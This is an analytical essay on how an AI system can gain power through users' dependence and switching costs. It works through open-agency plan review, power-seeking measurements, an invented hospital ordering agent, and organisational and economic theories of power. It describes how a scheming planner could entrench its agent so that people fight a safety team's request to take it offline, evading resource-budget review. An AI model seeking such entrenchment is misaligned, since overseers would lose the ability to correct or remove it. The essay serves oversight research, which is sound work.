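# Dependency and lock-in as influence an AI system gains without owning anything

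## What a plan's resource budget records and what it misses

An AI system gains influence through dependence when people or organisations need it so much that they will make concessions to keep it running. It can have this influence without owning money or computers or holding accounts in its own name, because the influence comes from what would happen to its users if it stopped. Ordinary suppliers have long had this kind of influence. A company that has run its payroll on one program for fifteen years may well pay a higher licence fee rather than switch, although the seller has no claim on anything the company owns.

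Discussions of power in AI safety more often concern systems that acquire things, such as money, computing power, passwords or copies of themselves, than systems that people come to depend on. An acquisition usually leaves a record that a reviewer can look for. Dependence builds up in other people's staffing, habits and plans, where there may be no record of it. This becomes a practical problem when AI systems write plans and others decide whether to approve them based on a list of what each plan will use.

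### Planning, review and execution as separate jobs

Suppose one AI system, the planner, proposes a plan. A plan reviewer, which may be a person, a team or another system, must approve the plan before a separate process carries it out.

This division of labour comes from writing on "open agency", chiefly by Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple, who also writes as "davidad". In *The Open Agency Model*, published in early 2023, Drexler compared two pictures of advanced AI. In the older picture, a single agent has its own goals, forms plans that outsiders may be unable to read, and acts on them. In Drexler's alternative, people supply a goal as a prompt, several generative models write competing plans, and independent critics help to select among them. Most proposals are discarded, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets. In Drexler's *AI Safety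 Without Trusting AI* (2025), humans choose the plan, with competing AI systems as their advisers. Other AI systems oversee the work by monitoring budgets, milestones and compliance with regulations, and report to people.

Drexler warns that the planner in this architecture could still be powerful, because the architecture separates roles, and one very capable model could in principle fill several or all of them. The separation stops the planner from acting on a plan that nobody has approved, so it can change the world only through approved plans.

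Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022) proposed a similar but more mathematical split. It separated modeling the world and recording what people want from planning against that model, and separated both from acting in real time. Before deployment, stakeholders would review reports on the proposed policy and on how the world would go without it, then decide by something like a weighted vote.

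He later marked that draft as largely outdated and pointed readers to a newer document. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, describes a "gatekeeper", an AI that checks an autonomous system against a mathematical model of its surroundings and a specification of what counts as harm. The system would go into service only with a proof, which separate software can check, that the probability of serious harm stays under a stated limit. Human teams would audit the model. In the second version of the thesis, in May 2026, Ammann judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely and turned the effort towards verification tools and the resilience of society. Drexler pointed out in 2023 that looser forms of the separation were already common. In travel planning, for example, a system can propose options, and the only task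 to carry out is making the reservations.

### Why a reviewer checks what a plan acquires

A resource budget states what money, compute, accounts and permissions a plan may acquire or use. Budgets control costs, as they do in any organisation, but in the open-agency writings they also serve a safety purpose. A single agent with open-ended goals might make secret plans to gain power, and Drexler responds that "Bounded tasks include time and budget constraints."

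The worry behind this is that resources help with a great many goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue them, a claim that goes by the name of the instrumental convergence thesis. The part about usefulness has an exact, if modest, form in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of policies (complete rules for acting) open to a planner now, and let $\Pi_2$ be a larger set that extra resources open up and that still contains everything in $\Pi_1$. Write $V(\pi \mid h)$ for the expected value, by the planner's own objective, of following policy $\pi$ after history $h$. Then

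$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi \mid h) \ \ge\ \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi \mid h).$$

Here "sup" means the highest value that policies in the set can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Adding policies to the set cannot lower this value, whatever the objective, as long as the old policies stay available and keep their value. Spare servers can leave a planner worse off if somebody has to pay for and maintain them. Even free resources may add nothing, since the two sides of the inequality can be equal.

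An agent may not pursue everything that would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims: that certain things would help with many goals, and that many agents would pursue those things. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but questions how much it can predict, because we cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals.

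A reviewer can grant both points and still audit the budget. Thorstad criticizes the argument that AI systems will seek power to the point of disempowering humanity. An audit assumes only that needless acquisitions are more common in plans with an undisclosed purpose than in plans without one. If a plan for ordering medicines asks for administrator rights over the payroll system, the reviewer has reason to ask why, whether or not intelligent agents in general tend to seek power. Budgets can also grow without any hidden purpose. A commenter on Drexler's post objected that even when the individual agents mostly behave well, the system as a whole faces immense pressure towards a larger budget.

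But calling an acquisition needless requires defining what the task needs. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put language models in charge of routine administration on an isolated Linux machine. They defined the minimum resources and permissions for each task and counted as power-seeking only what a model did beyond that minimum. One task asks for a new user, "auditor", who can read the log files and do nothing else. A model that creates the user and also gives itself unrestricted administrator rights exceeds that minimum.

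Across seven models and 2,800 tasks, the corrected estimates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 percent per model. The AI judges that read the transcripts tended to flag harmless extra work, so the researchers calibrated them against human annotations. When the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, the judges detected it every time. Comparing what a system took with what it needed can therefore work as a test, at least over a single session of ten tasks, which was the length of each run.

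### An ordering agent for twelve hospitals

In an invented example, a planner proposes an ordering agent for the pharmacies of 12 hospitals, where 30 human buyers together handle 12,000 order lines a week (an order line is one product on one order). The agent would forecast demand and place orders through the hospitals' own accounts, within a fixed allowance of money and compute. The reviewer checks the resource budget, finds nothing the task doesn't need, and approves the plan.

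Three years later an auditor checks the budget again and, out of curiosity, also walks around the pharmacies and telephones some suppliers.

| | At approval | Three years later | In the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and compute | Fixed allowance | Same allowance | Yes |
| Accounts and permissions | Ordering through the hospitals' accounts | Same | Yes |
| Human buyers | 30 | 6 | No |
| Basis of suppliers' production plans | Their own estimates | The agent's forecasts | No |

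The audit found no breach of the budget, and by the standard Azarm and colleagues used, the agent's excess is zero because it never took more than its minimum. But the hospitals can no longer treat the agent as one of several ways to order. At the old pace of 400 lines a week each, the six remaining buyers could place only a fifth of the orders, and the suppliers have arranged their factories around forecasts they expect to keep receiving. If the agent's operator doubled its fee, the pharmacy managers would have strong reasons to pay it, and if a safety team wanted the agent offline for a month of tests, they would have strong reasons to fight the request.

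All of this could have happened without a scheming planner. The agent may have been the best option proposed, and the hospitals may have had a good reason for every post they gave up. But a planner that wanted to make its agent hard to remove could have submitted the same plan with the same budget, and the reviewer could not have used the list of resources to tell the two planners apart.

The open-agency writings do not close this gap. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that bounded tasks give a system no general reason to seek power, since an assignment with a deadline and a budget is not open-ended and doing it well means consuming fewer resources. The ordering agent fits that description. Its low resource use probably increased hospitals' dependence on it, because they are more willing to rely on a cheap agent than on an expensive one. The same essay describes a robust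 structure in which "no component is critical". Even if that is true of AI components that check one another's work, the pharmacy that uses the result may still depend critically on the system. Drexler does mention "unwanted dependencies" in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, but he means dependencies among the AI components and proposes limited communication between them as part of a defence against collusion.

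davidad came somewhat nearer. One of his hypotheses was that time limits on what a system optimises for could let high-performing agents avoid lock-in. He had in mind a policy that might run for decades with effects on the whole world, which is a grander matter than a pharmacy contract. Still, the idea carries over in part: a system that scores nothing for events after a certain date has less reason to entrench itself. Such a limit acts on the system's incentives, however, and the 24 buyers are gone whatever the agent's incentives were.

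### Routes to influence, and the terms for them

An AI system can gain influence without owning anything when switching costs are high, meaning that replacing it would take so much rebuilding, testing and retraining that its users accept worse terms instead. Its influence can also grow as people and organisations shed the staff, skills and routines it has made unnecessary, because they then lose the means of doing without it. The same can happen when the system becomes a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone stops everything that relies on it.

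A party has a dependency on another if its work would suffer when the other stopped supplying something. A hospital has many dependencies, from electricity to laundry, but a supplier it could replace within days has little hold over it. The switching cost is the one-off cost of moving from one supplier or system to another. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a user with a system they would not pick if choosing afresh. If the hospitals would pick the same agent again today, they have a dependency without lock-in.

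What the user could do instead largely determines how much a dependency matters. A party's outside option is the best it can do if the present relationship ends. The fallback is the means of carrying on without the system, by hand or with a substitute. For the pharmacies, the fallback is at first six buyers and whatever they remember of the old procedures. Exit time is how long users need to replace the system everywhere they rely on it.

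Two further terms measure the damage, and they are easy to confuse. Let $W$ be the user's position with the system running, $R$ the position after its removal, and $N$ the position the user would have had without ever adopting it. Then

$$\text{removal loss} = W - R, \qquad \text{shortfall} = \max(0,\ N - R).$$

In a made-up example, a pharmacy's service to its wards scores 100 if it never adopted the agent, 120 with the agent running, and 70 in the weeks after somebody switches the agent off. The removal loss is 50. Of that, 20 points are the benefit the agent had added, and the other 30 are the shortfall, which is how much worse off the pharmacy is than if it had never adopted the agent. Had the pharmacy kept all its buyers in practice, the score after removal, $R$, might have been 100, with a removal loss of 20 and no shortfall. The removal loss and the shortfall both change over time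 as the user rebuilds what it gave up.

A reviewer who compares a plan with the status quo looks at $W$ and $N$. The reports in davidad's draft make that comparison, and Ammann gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. She also asks whether institutions can absorb such technology without losing the channels people use to keep those institutions aligned with their interests, a concern that partly overlaps with dependence. A specification could also limit $R$, but somebody would first have to run the model with the ordering agent switched off in its third year, with six buyers on staff and the suppliers waiting for a forecast.

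## How being needed gives power without ownership

The pharmacies in the invented example would pay a doubled fee because they could hardly do without the ordering agent. Sociologists developed a general account of this kind of influence in the 1960s. Economists later reached a similar one by asking why a company's owners cannot always control the people who work for it. In both accounts, one party's power depends on what the other would lose if the relationship ended.

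### Power as the other party's dependence

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) treats power as a property of the relation between two parties, either of which can be a person or a group. Emerson objected to studies that ranked the people in a community by how powerful they were. The same person may dominate one neighbour and give way to another, so saying that someone "has power" means little unless we know over whom.

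Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A. The same holds in the other direction:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}, \qquad P_{BA} = D_{AB}.$$

B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A supplies, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere. Emerson left how the two combine to experiment, but he insisted on counting the difficulty and expense of using the alternatives. An employee with other job offers depends less on the present employer, unless those jobs would mean a long and expensive commute. Likewise, a rival ordering agent that takes a year to install is a poor alternative for a hospital, even if it would run just as well afterwards.

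Usefulness alone gives little power. Emerson asked whether a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder because the pitcher contributes more or because good pitchers are harder to find. He thought that scarcity is decisive in shaping these values over time. An AI system can have a strong hold on its users by doing even a modest job, if nobody else could take that job over at short notice. If three rivals offer the same service, it may have almost no hold, however brilliant it is.

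Power in this sense is a potential that becomes visible only when A demands something B would rather not give, so years of smooth service are no evidence that a supplier lacks it. Whether unused or unintended influence counts as power is a separate dispute. The power also extends beyond what B depends on A for. In Emerson's example, a person depends on someone for love and respect and follows them into crime. Similarly, an operator that the pharmacies need for ordering could ask them for unrelated things, such as patient data.

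Dependence usually runs both ways. The operator of the ordering agent needs the hospitals' fees, but it has several hundred other customers, so it could lose one hospital more easily than that hospital could lose the agent. Emerson defined A's power advantage as A's power over B minus B's power over A, or $P_{AB} - P_{BA}$. Even when the difference is zero, each party may have a great deal of power over the other.

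He expected unequal relations to change, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker one then looks for relief. His scheme allows four ways back towards balance:

- B comes to want less of what A supplies.
- B finds other sources for it.
- A comes to want more of what B supplies, often because B gives A status, which costs B little.
- A loses its alternatives to B, typically because B and others in the same position join together.

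People who depend on a single provider can weaken its power by finding others. In Emerson's example, a single lender serves a community of house builders, who are ready to welcome new lenders. Dependent people can also band together, as workers do in trade unions. An employer can replace a worker who bargains alone with the next one in the queue, but a union takes that alternative away.

Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which B changes its values or methods so that A's demands hurt less. A pharmacy that rearranges its shifts around the agent's maintenance schedule will stop minding the schedule, but it still needs the agent as much as before and is just as exposed to the next demand.

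The direct evidence for Emerson's scheme is limited but supports it. Emerson briefly reported two experiments in which people conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less if other groups accepted them. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between Perceived Position Power*, 53 managers answered a questionnaire about their own position, and those who depended more on others saw themselves as less powerful. Self-reports from 53 people can show that power and dependence vary as Emerson supposed, but not that power equals dependence.

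### Owning an asset and being hard to replace

A rival account in economics, the property-rights theory, traces power to ownership. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set it out in 1986, and Hart developed it further with John Moore. No contract covers every situation, so the parties to a business will sooner or later have to bargain over something it left out. Whoever owns an asset that production requires then has more bargaining power, because the owner can withhold it. According to this theory, a reviewer who wants to know who will have power should look at who owns what.

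The theory explains part of the hospitals' situation, since the operator presumably owns the software. But the operator also owned it on the day of approval, when 30 buyers could still have placed every order without it. Over three years, ownership stayed the same, but the operator's bargaining position improved because the hospitals came to need the software more, which a record of ownership would not show.

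Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, ask where power comes from when a firm has no unique asset that somebody could own and sell. Their example is the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi, whose institutional investors worried about its direction and tried to impose discipline by cutting the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him, so the investors lost a sizeable part of the firm even though they kept their legal rights.

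Rajan and Zingales think Saatchi's own talent explains only part of his power. His colleagues and clients had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him. This tied them to him, so one scarce resource, his talent, gave him control over others that he did not own. Power of this kind has to be built up through working arrangements, whereas an owner can transfer power over a machine by selling it. The agent gained power in the same way when the pharmacies and their suppliers arranged their work around it.

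In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Rajan and Zingales argue that a firm can give people power without ownership by giving them access to a critical resource, meaning the ability to use it or work with it. Someone with access can specialise, becoming more valuable in that setting and hard to replace. Rajan and Zingales argue that access can give people better incentives than ownership, for two reasons. The power that comes with access depends more on making the right investment, whereas an owner can withhold the asset whether or not they make that investment. Ownership can also discourage specialisation, since an asset tailored to one relationship may be worth less elsewhere.

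Rajan and Zingales meant this to explain how firms motivate people, and for that purpose the power is a benefit. A plan reviewer has to treat it as a risk. The ordering agent's permission to work through the hospitals' accounts is a grant of access. It appears in the resource budget with a fixed scope, but the power that grows out of it has no such limit.

They noticed the same gap in company accounts, which list assets and cash flows but not the firm's ability to keep the people it relies on. They suggested that firms at least disclose how well they retain key employees. They wrote that Saatchi's pay might have looked excessive by industry standards but was not excessive given his power. Directors who wanted a larger share for the shareholders should have involved themselves much earlier in who reported to whom and which clients each person saw.

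The case of one advertising man illustrates the point but hardly tests it. Rajan and Zingales also cite the business scholar Amar Bhide, who reported that people exploiting an opportunity created by their previous employer had founded 71 percent of the companies on the Inc 500, a list of young, fast-growing American firms. That figure shows how often something valuable leaves a company despite its property rights, but not how often people win concessions by threatening to leave, which is closer to the hospitals' problem.

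### Control over what the rules cannot settle

Some people become hard to replace because they deal with problems that nobody else can handle. *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter in French sociologist Michel Crozier's 1964 book on bureaucracy, draws on studies of a clerical agency and a state-run industrial monopoly. In both organizations, detailed rules fixed each person's duties, and seniority or competitive examinations decided nearly every promotion. Supervisors could give few favours or punishments, so they had little power over their subordinates.

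In the monopoly's factories, machine breakdowns were the main thing the rules could not settle in advance, and it was the maintenance workers who could repair the machines. Production workers and supervisors therefore depended on a group that had no authority over them. Most of the lower supervisors had become so detached from their work that they took no pride even in duties they could perform without the maintenance workers interfering.

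Crozier claims that where nearly everything is predictable, whoever controls a remaining source of uncertainty has power over the people it affects, and that the fewer such sources there are, the more power each one gives. He found that experts are strongest where rules govern everything except their own work, so organisations that write more rules to keep power in check can end up giving those experts more of it.

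Their position lasts only while nobody can reduce that work to rules. If the hospitals could write the agent's forecasting method down in a manual, a new buyer could apply it and the agent would be easier to replace. They may be unable to write one if even the developers of the forecasting model cannot fully explain it.

*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) turned Crozier's observation into a theory of why some departments have more power than others. It traced power to the division of labour, which leaves each department relying on work that others do. A department gains power from the combination of coping with uncertainty for the others, being hard to replace, and doing work that is central to theirs. After three years, the ordering agent meets all three conditions. It handles the uncertainty about next month's demand,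 the six remaining buyers cannot take over from it, and the wards, pharmacies and suppliers all wait for its orders.

The agent had much less power when it was approved, although it coped with the same uncertainty, because the hospitals had 30 buyers who could do its work. Coping well with a risk leaves a department in a weak position if nobody else cares about that risk or if any temporary worker could replace the department.

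In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), Hickson recalled that the project began with a textbook footnote announcing Crozier's book. The team chose small breweries and then packaging factories for its test because each had the same easily understood set of departments, and it gathered data by several methods. Hinings, Hickson and colleagues published the test in *Structural conditions of intraorganizational power* (1974). Hickson judged that 22 months of work had produced clear results, though he was assessing his own project.

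Later support was weaker. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. In that version, how far the listed conditions give a department power depends on its actual control over what others depend on. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, objected on theoretical grounds, arguing that the new version was open to the same kind of criticism as earlier models of this family, which critics had faulted for neglecting how power works inside organisations.

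None of these studies involved an AI system, and a brewery's departments are made up of people who can complain, form alliances and ask for things. The findings about the dependent side are the safest to apply to AI. Whether the other departments could manage without the engineers is a fact about those departments, and would still be one if software did the engineers' work.

### The removal loss in numbers

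These theories predict which way power moves but not by how much. Removal loss and shortfall are not terms from Emerson or from Rajan and Zingales, but they can be used to measure the dependence that all three describe.

As before, $W$, $N$ and $R$ are the user's positions with the system, without ever adopting it, and after its removal. Two further quantities determine $R$. Let $B$ be the value of the best substitute once it is working, whether that is a rival product or a team of people, and let $S$ be the switching cost. Then

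$$R = B - S.$$

All of these must cover the same period, such as the first year after removal, because $S$ is a one-off cost and the others accrue over time. If there are several substitutes, the best is the one with the highest value after subtracting its switching cost, which may well be a mediocre one that the user can set up within days.

When the user ends up below the position it would have had without the system, so that $R$ is less than $N$, the removal loss splits into two parts:

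$$\underbrace{W - R}_{\text{removal loss}} = \underbrace{(W - N)}_{\text{benefit}} + \underbrace{(N - R)}_{\text{shortfall}}.$$

Suppose a hospital would score 100 if it had never adopted the agent, scores 130 with the agent running, and would score 115 with the best substitute. Only the switching cost varies.

| Switching cost $S$ | Position after removal $R$ | Removal loss | Benefit lost | Shortfall |
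|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 17 (early on) | 98 | 32 | 30 | 2 |
| 45 (later) | 70 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

In the first row, the hospital comes out ahead even after losing the agent, because the substitute is better than the old way of working and the switching cost is low. A shortfall appears once the switching cost exceeds $B - N$, which here is 15. Above that, each point of switching cost adds one point to both the shortfall and the removal loss.

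Between the second row and the third, the agent does not improve and its rivals do not get worse, so the benefit stays at 30. The loss still nearly doubles, because retraining, rebuilt connections and lost practice push $S$ from 17 to 45. A review that looked only at the agent's performance would miss this increase.

### From a loss to a concession

A hospital that would lose 60 without the agent would give up anything worth less than 60 to keep it. The 60 measures Emerson's resistance and is the most the other side can extract. How much the hospital actually gives up depends on the bargaining.

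Let $M$ be what the operator would lose if the contract ended, and let $F$ be an increase in the fee. If they fail to agree, the hospital loses $W - R$ and the operator loses $M$, so by agreeing they save $(W - R) + M$ between them. Suppose the operator secures a share $\beta$ of this amount. Its gain from agreeing is $M + F$, the old profit plus the increase, so

$$M + F = \beta\,[(W - R) + M],$$

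$$F = \beta\,(W - R) - (1 - \beta)\,M.$$

With an equal split, which John Nash's bargaining solution gives in this setting, $\beta$ is one half and $F$ is $\frac{1}{2}[(W - R) - M]$. If each party's loss measures its dependence, $F$ is half of Emerson's power advantage. If $M = 10$, the fee rises by 11 early on, when the removal loss is 32. Later, when the loss is 60, the fee rises by 25, and the hospital's position falls from 130 to 105.

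The hospital is still better off than if it had never adopted the agent. But if the operator can secure three quarters of what is at stake, the later increase is 42.5 and the hospital ends up at 87.5, which is worse than if it had never adopted the agent. The hospital would still be right to pay, because leaving would bring it down to 70.

Besides paying fees, the hospital might make concessions such as postponing an inspection, granting wider permissions or accepting slower repairs. The same ceiling applies to all of these, but the split in the formula applies exactly only if the concession is worth as much to the operator as the hospital loses by making it. The formula does not determine who would collect the concession, which could be the operator, the developer or conceivably the system itself.

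Emerson's remedies change particular terms in the formula. A second supplier raises $B$ or lowers $S$, which reduces the removal loss. A hospital that becomes one of the operator's main sources of income raises $M$. Under an equal split, if $M$ exceeds the hospital's own loss, $F$ becomes negative and the hospital gets a discount.

Hospitals can also gain by bargaining as a group, but only if losing them all at once would hurt the operator more than in proportion to their number. If 12 hospitals each face a loss of 60 and the operator would lose 10 per hospital, bargaining together gains them nothing, because both sides' losses are 12 times as large. But if losing all 12 would force the operator to close, at a loss of 400 instead of 120, an equal split gives a total increase of 160, or about 13 per hospital instead of 25.

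The model depends heavily on the assumption that disagreement leads to removal. If the contract obliges the operator to continue at the old fee during a dispute, the hospital loses nothing when negotiations fail, and the operator has nothing to threaten it with. The removal loss is still 60, but it gives the operator no leverage until the contract expires. This is also why incomplete contracts matter in the property-rights theory. Dependence leads to concessions in situations the contract does not cover.

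The operator may also hold back because it worries about its reputation with other customers, or because it underestimates how much the hospital needs the agent. The removal loss is therefore a better guide to what a user could be made to give up than to what it will actually give up.

### Being useful and being a trap

One objection is that people miss anything useful when it goes. A hospital would suffer if it lost an excellent surgeon, but nobody would call the surgeon dangerous. If every valuable service counts as a source of power, a reviewer who worries about power will end up preferring plans that do little good.

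The objection is right about part of the removal loss. The benefit, $W - N$, is the good the system does, and a user who loses only that ends up where it would have been anyway. Only the shortfall measures how trapped the user is. For example, suppose two plans each have a removal loss of 60. The user is free to go back under the plan with a benefit of 60 and no shortfall, but not under the one with a benefit of 30 and a shortfall of 30.

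In bargaining, however, the two parts are interchangeable. The formula for $F$ contains $W - R$ as a whole, so an operator can threaten to take away a benefit as effectively as it can threaten to inflict a shortfall. The excellent surgeon can ask for a rise as well. The difference lies in how far the demands can go. In the later stage of the example, with a switching cost of 45, it works out as follows (supposing that, for a new customer, the agent and its substitute would cost the same to set up):

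| Increase in the fee | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 | Stays, and would choose the agent again |
| 15 to 30 | Stays, but would choose the substitute if starting afresh |
| 30 to 60 | Stays, and is worse off than if it had never adopted the agent |
| Above 60 | Leaves |

Lock-in begins when concessions reach 15, where switching costs start to keep the hospital with a system it would no longer choose. Concessions of up to 30 come out of the benefit the agent gave the hospital, and anything beyond that leaves the hospital worse off than it would have been without the agent. The third band covers these further concessions, and its width is the shortfall. With the early switching cost of 17, the hospital would leave at 32, so the band is only 2 points wide and an operator could take little more than the benefit itself.

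The split depends on getting $N$ right, which gets harder as more users adopt a system. Suppose so many hospitals adopt the agent that suppliers stop answering the telephone. A hospital that had refused it would now be at 80 instead of 100. Measured against that hospital, the benefit is 50 and the shortfall only 10, but an adopter still loses 60 if the agent is removed and is no freer than before. For a plan that covers a whole region, the better baseline is a region where nobody adopted the agent, which puts $N$ back at 100 and the shortfall at 30.

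Adopting an agent can be reasonable even if removing it would cause a shortfall. A hospital that gains 30 every year for ten years might accept a small yearly chance of falling 30 below its old position for one year. This reasoning holds if removal would be an accident, because the shortfall then matters only if removal happens. But once someone can threaten removal and the hospital knows it, the shortfall affects the terms of every renewal, even if the agent never stops running.

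## Switching costs and how they grow

As the hospital's switching cost rose, the operator could demand a higher fee. Vendors anticipate this when they compete for new customers. Economists studying how that competition affects prices have found that a vendor can lock in its customers without making an unusual profit from them.

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces switching costs to any investment a buyer makes for one seller and would have to repeat for another. Moving a bank account takes paperwork, and changing software means learning a new program. Airlines create a switching cost on purpose when they reward passengers for flying with them again. If the cost is large, the first purchase commits the buyer to later ones, although the contract often covers only the first.

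### Two vendors and one customer

The standard model comes from *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006). Two identical vendors compete for one customer over two years. Suppose that each vendor spends 10 a year to provide the service, and that changing vendors after the first year would cost the customer 6. Money counts the same in both years, with no discounting.

The model also assumes that the customer values the service at more than 16 in each year, and that the vendors cannot commit in the first year to a price for the second.

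In the second year, the customer already uses vendor A. Vendor B cannot charge less than 10 without making a loss, and the customer would have to spend another 6 to switch, so moving to B would cost at least 16 in all. A can therefore charge just under 16 and keep the customer, for a profit of about 6.

In the first year the customer is still free to choose, and both vendors know that the winner will earn 6 in the second year. If A offers a price of 7, it loses 3 now and gains 6 later, so B can offer a price of 6 and still make a profit overall. They keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 4, where the first-year loss cancels the second-year profit.

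| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Vendor's cost | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Vendor's profit | −6 | 6 | 0 |

With $c$ for the yearly cost and $s$ for the switching cost, the prices are

$$p_2 = c + s, \qquad p_1 = c - s, \qquad p_1 + p_2 = 2c.$$

The switching cost does not affect the total. The customer pays 20, the same as if changing vendors were free and the price were 10 each year. This holds even if the customer does not foresee the increase, because both vendors would raise the price by the same amount, so foreseeing it would give the customer no reason to prefer either.

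The result depends on each assumption. If the customer could do the work by hand and so valued the service at only 13, A could charge no more than 13 in the second year, and the first price would be 7. A decent fallback limits the increase even when the switching cost is high. If the vendors could commit to both years' prices at the start, they would compete on the total, and A could not raise the price later. But Farrell and Klemperer warn that fixing the price does little good if the contract cannot also fix the quality. A hospital with a five-year price guarantee may still wait longer each year for technical support.

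### Why a vendor's accounts may not show lock-in

Over the two years, A's accounts would show revenue of 20 and costs of 20, just as in a market without lock-in, because the vendors competed away the money that lock-in would bring. But this competition did not make the customer freer to leave. In the second year, the customer would still give up anything worth less than 6 to avoid having to move.

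Suppose instead that A keeps the fee at 10 in the second year but also asks its customer, a hospital, for patient data that the hospital would have paid 5 to keep private. Staying now costs the hospital 15 and leaving costs 16, so it hands over the data. The accounts show only the same modest fee as before.

The hospital's upfront discount does not necessarily make up for its later concessions, because those concessions can harm people who received no discount. If the hospital postpones a safety test because the operator objects, its patients bear the risk.

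*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a related effect of lock-in, one that would not appear in any price. In the model, an AI vendor decides how much to spend on reducing harm, and its customer decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring is worth paying for only if evidence of harm gets the customer something, such as compensation or a credible threat to leave. A customer who cannot easily leave therefore monitors less, and the vendor, facing less risk of exposure, does less to prevent harm. In a worked example, lowering the switching cost from 9 to 1 cuts the probability of harm from 0.37 to 0.27. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the assumption that lock-in weakens a customer's recourse.

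In practice, vendors probably keep some of the gains, partly because prices rarely go below zero. Klemperer reports that most theoretical models find higher profits where switching costs exist, although he found little convincing evidence from real markets. With a switching cost of 12, the first price in the model would be −2, so the vendor would have to pay the customer to sign up, and such an offer also attracts people who take the money and never come back. If the vendors stop at zero, the winner charges 0 and then 22 and keeps a profit of 2. High profits can therefore be a sign of lock-in, but customers can be locked in even when profits are ordinary.

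### What a user has to rebuild

The switching cost in the model is a single number that everyone knows from the start. For an AI system, it is a pile of separate jobs, most of which do not exist on the day the customer signs. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists chat histories, the permissions of coding agents, the credentials that connect a model to other software, and collections of prompts and tests tuned to one model's behaviour. For the hospitals with the ordering agent, the list might look like this:

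| What the hospitals have built up | Example | What a move requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Instructions refined over months until the model stopped doubling urgent orders, and 500 test orders to check them | Rewriting the instructions and finding out where the new model goes wrong |
| Stored embeddings | A searchable index of 200,000 supplier documents | Processing every document again |
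| Accumulated memory | A record of the substitutes each ward will accept | Exporting the record, if the vendor allows it, or learning it again |
| Agent workflows | Steps for checking stock, placing an order and alerting a pharmacist | Reconnecting each step and granting permissions again |
| Security approval | A review of how the system handles patient data | A new review before the new system can touch live data |

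An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so software can search by meaning. Another model computes different numbers for the same text, so the hospitals may own every number in the index and still be unable to use it with a new model. If they have kept the original documents, they can recompute the index, which is tedious but seldom hard.

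Memory can be harder to replace because there may be no original record. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that a firm gains power over a user when only the firm can recall and put together their shared history. They offer a theory without data, but it fits the pharmacy example, where nobody wrote down which substitutes each ward accepts, because the agent remembered.

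The components of the switching cost grow at different rates. The hospitals need one security approval per system, but the prompts and memory grow every week through ordinary use, and no manager has to approve the increase. Any skill that the hospitals' own staff lose adds to the cost. A hospital that estimates its switching cost when it signs the contract will therefore underestimate the cost at renewal, when the estimate matters.

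The model's result also no longer holds if the switching cost grows unexpectedly. If both vendors expect a switching cost of 6, the first-year price is 4. If the cost turns out to be 9, A can charge 19 in the second year, and the customer pays 23 in all. The customer pays more because first-year competition could pass on only the gains that the vendors expected.

Vendors can also raise switching costs deliberately. Klemperer gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly changed the design of its razors so that other companies' blades would not fit. In AI, *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes profits moving from the model to the memory and interfaces around it. Vendor-hosted memory services and search indexes make it more expensive for customers to move their data elsewhere, so leaving can get harder even as the price of using the model falls.

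### The one-dollar deals

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the US government, agreed to deals that let federal agencies use OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude for a year at $1 per agency, and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. Michael Garland, a government procurement lawyer, set out the case against these deals in a 2026 commentary for Federal News Network. He compared them with the Department of Veterans Affairs' April 2025 contract for Microsoft software, which costs $930 million a year, and suggested that a $1 deal might become a similar contract after 30 years.

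Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, had already filed formal protests, calling the deals "100% designed to get people locked in." The Government Accountability Office dismissed the protests in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether the deals would cause lock-in. By Garland's account, the deals covered the vendors' own chat products but generally not the programming interfaces (APIs) that let an agency's software send requests to a model. With APIs, an agency could build its own tools and route each request to whichever vendor it chose.

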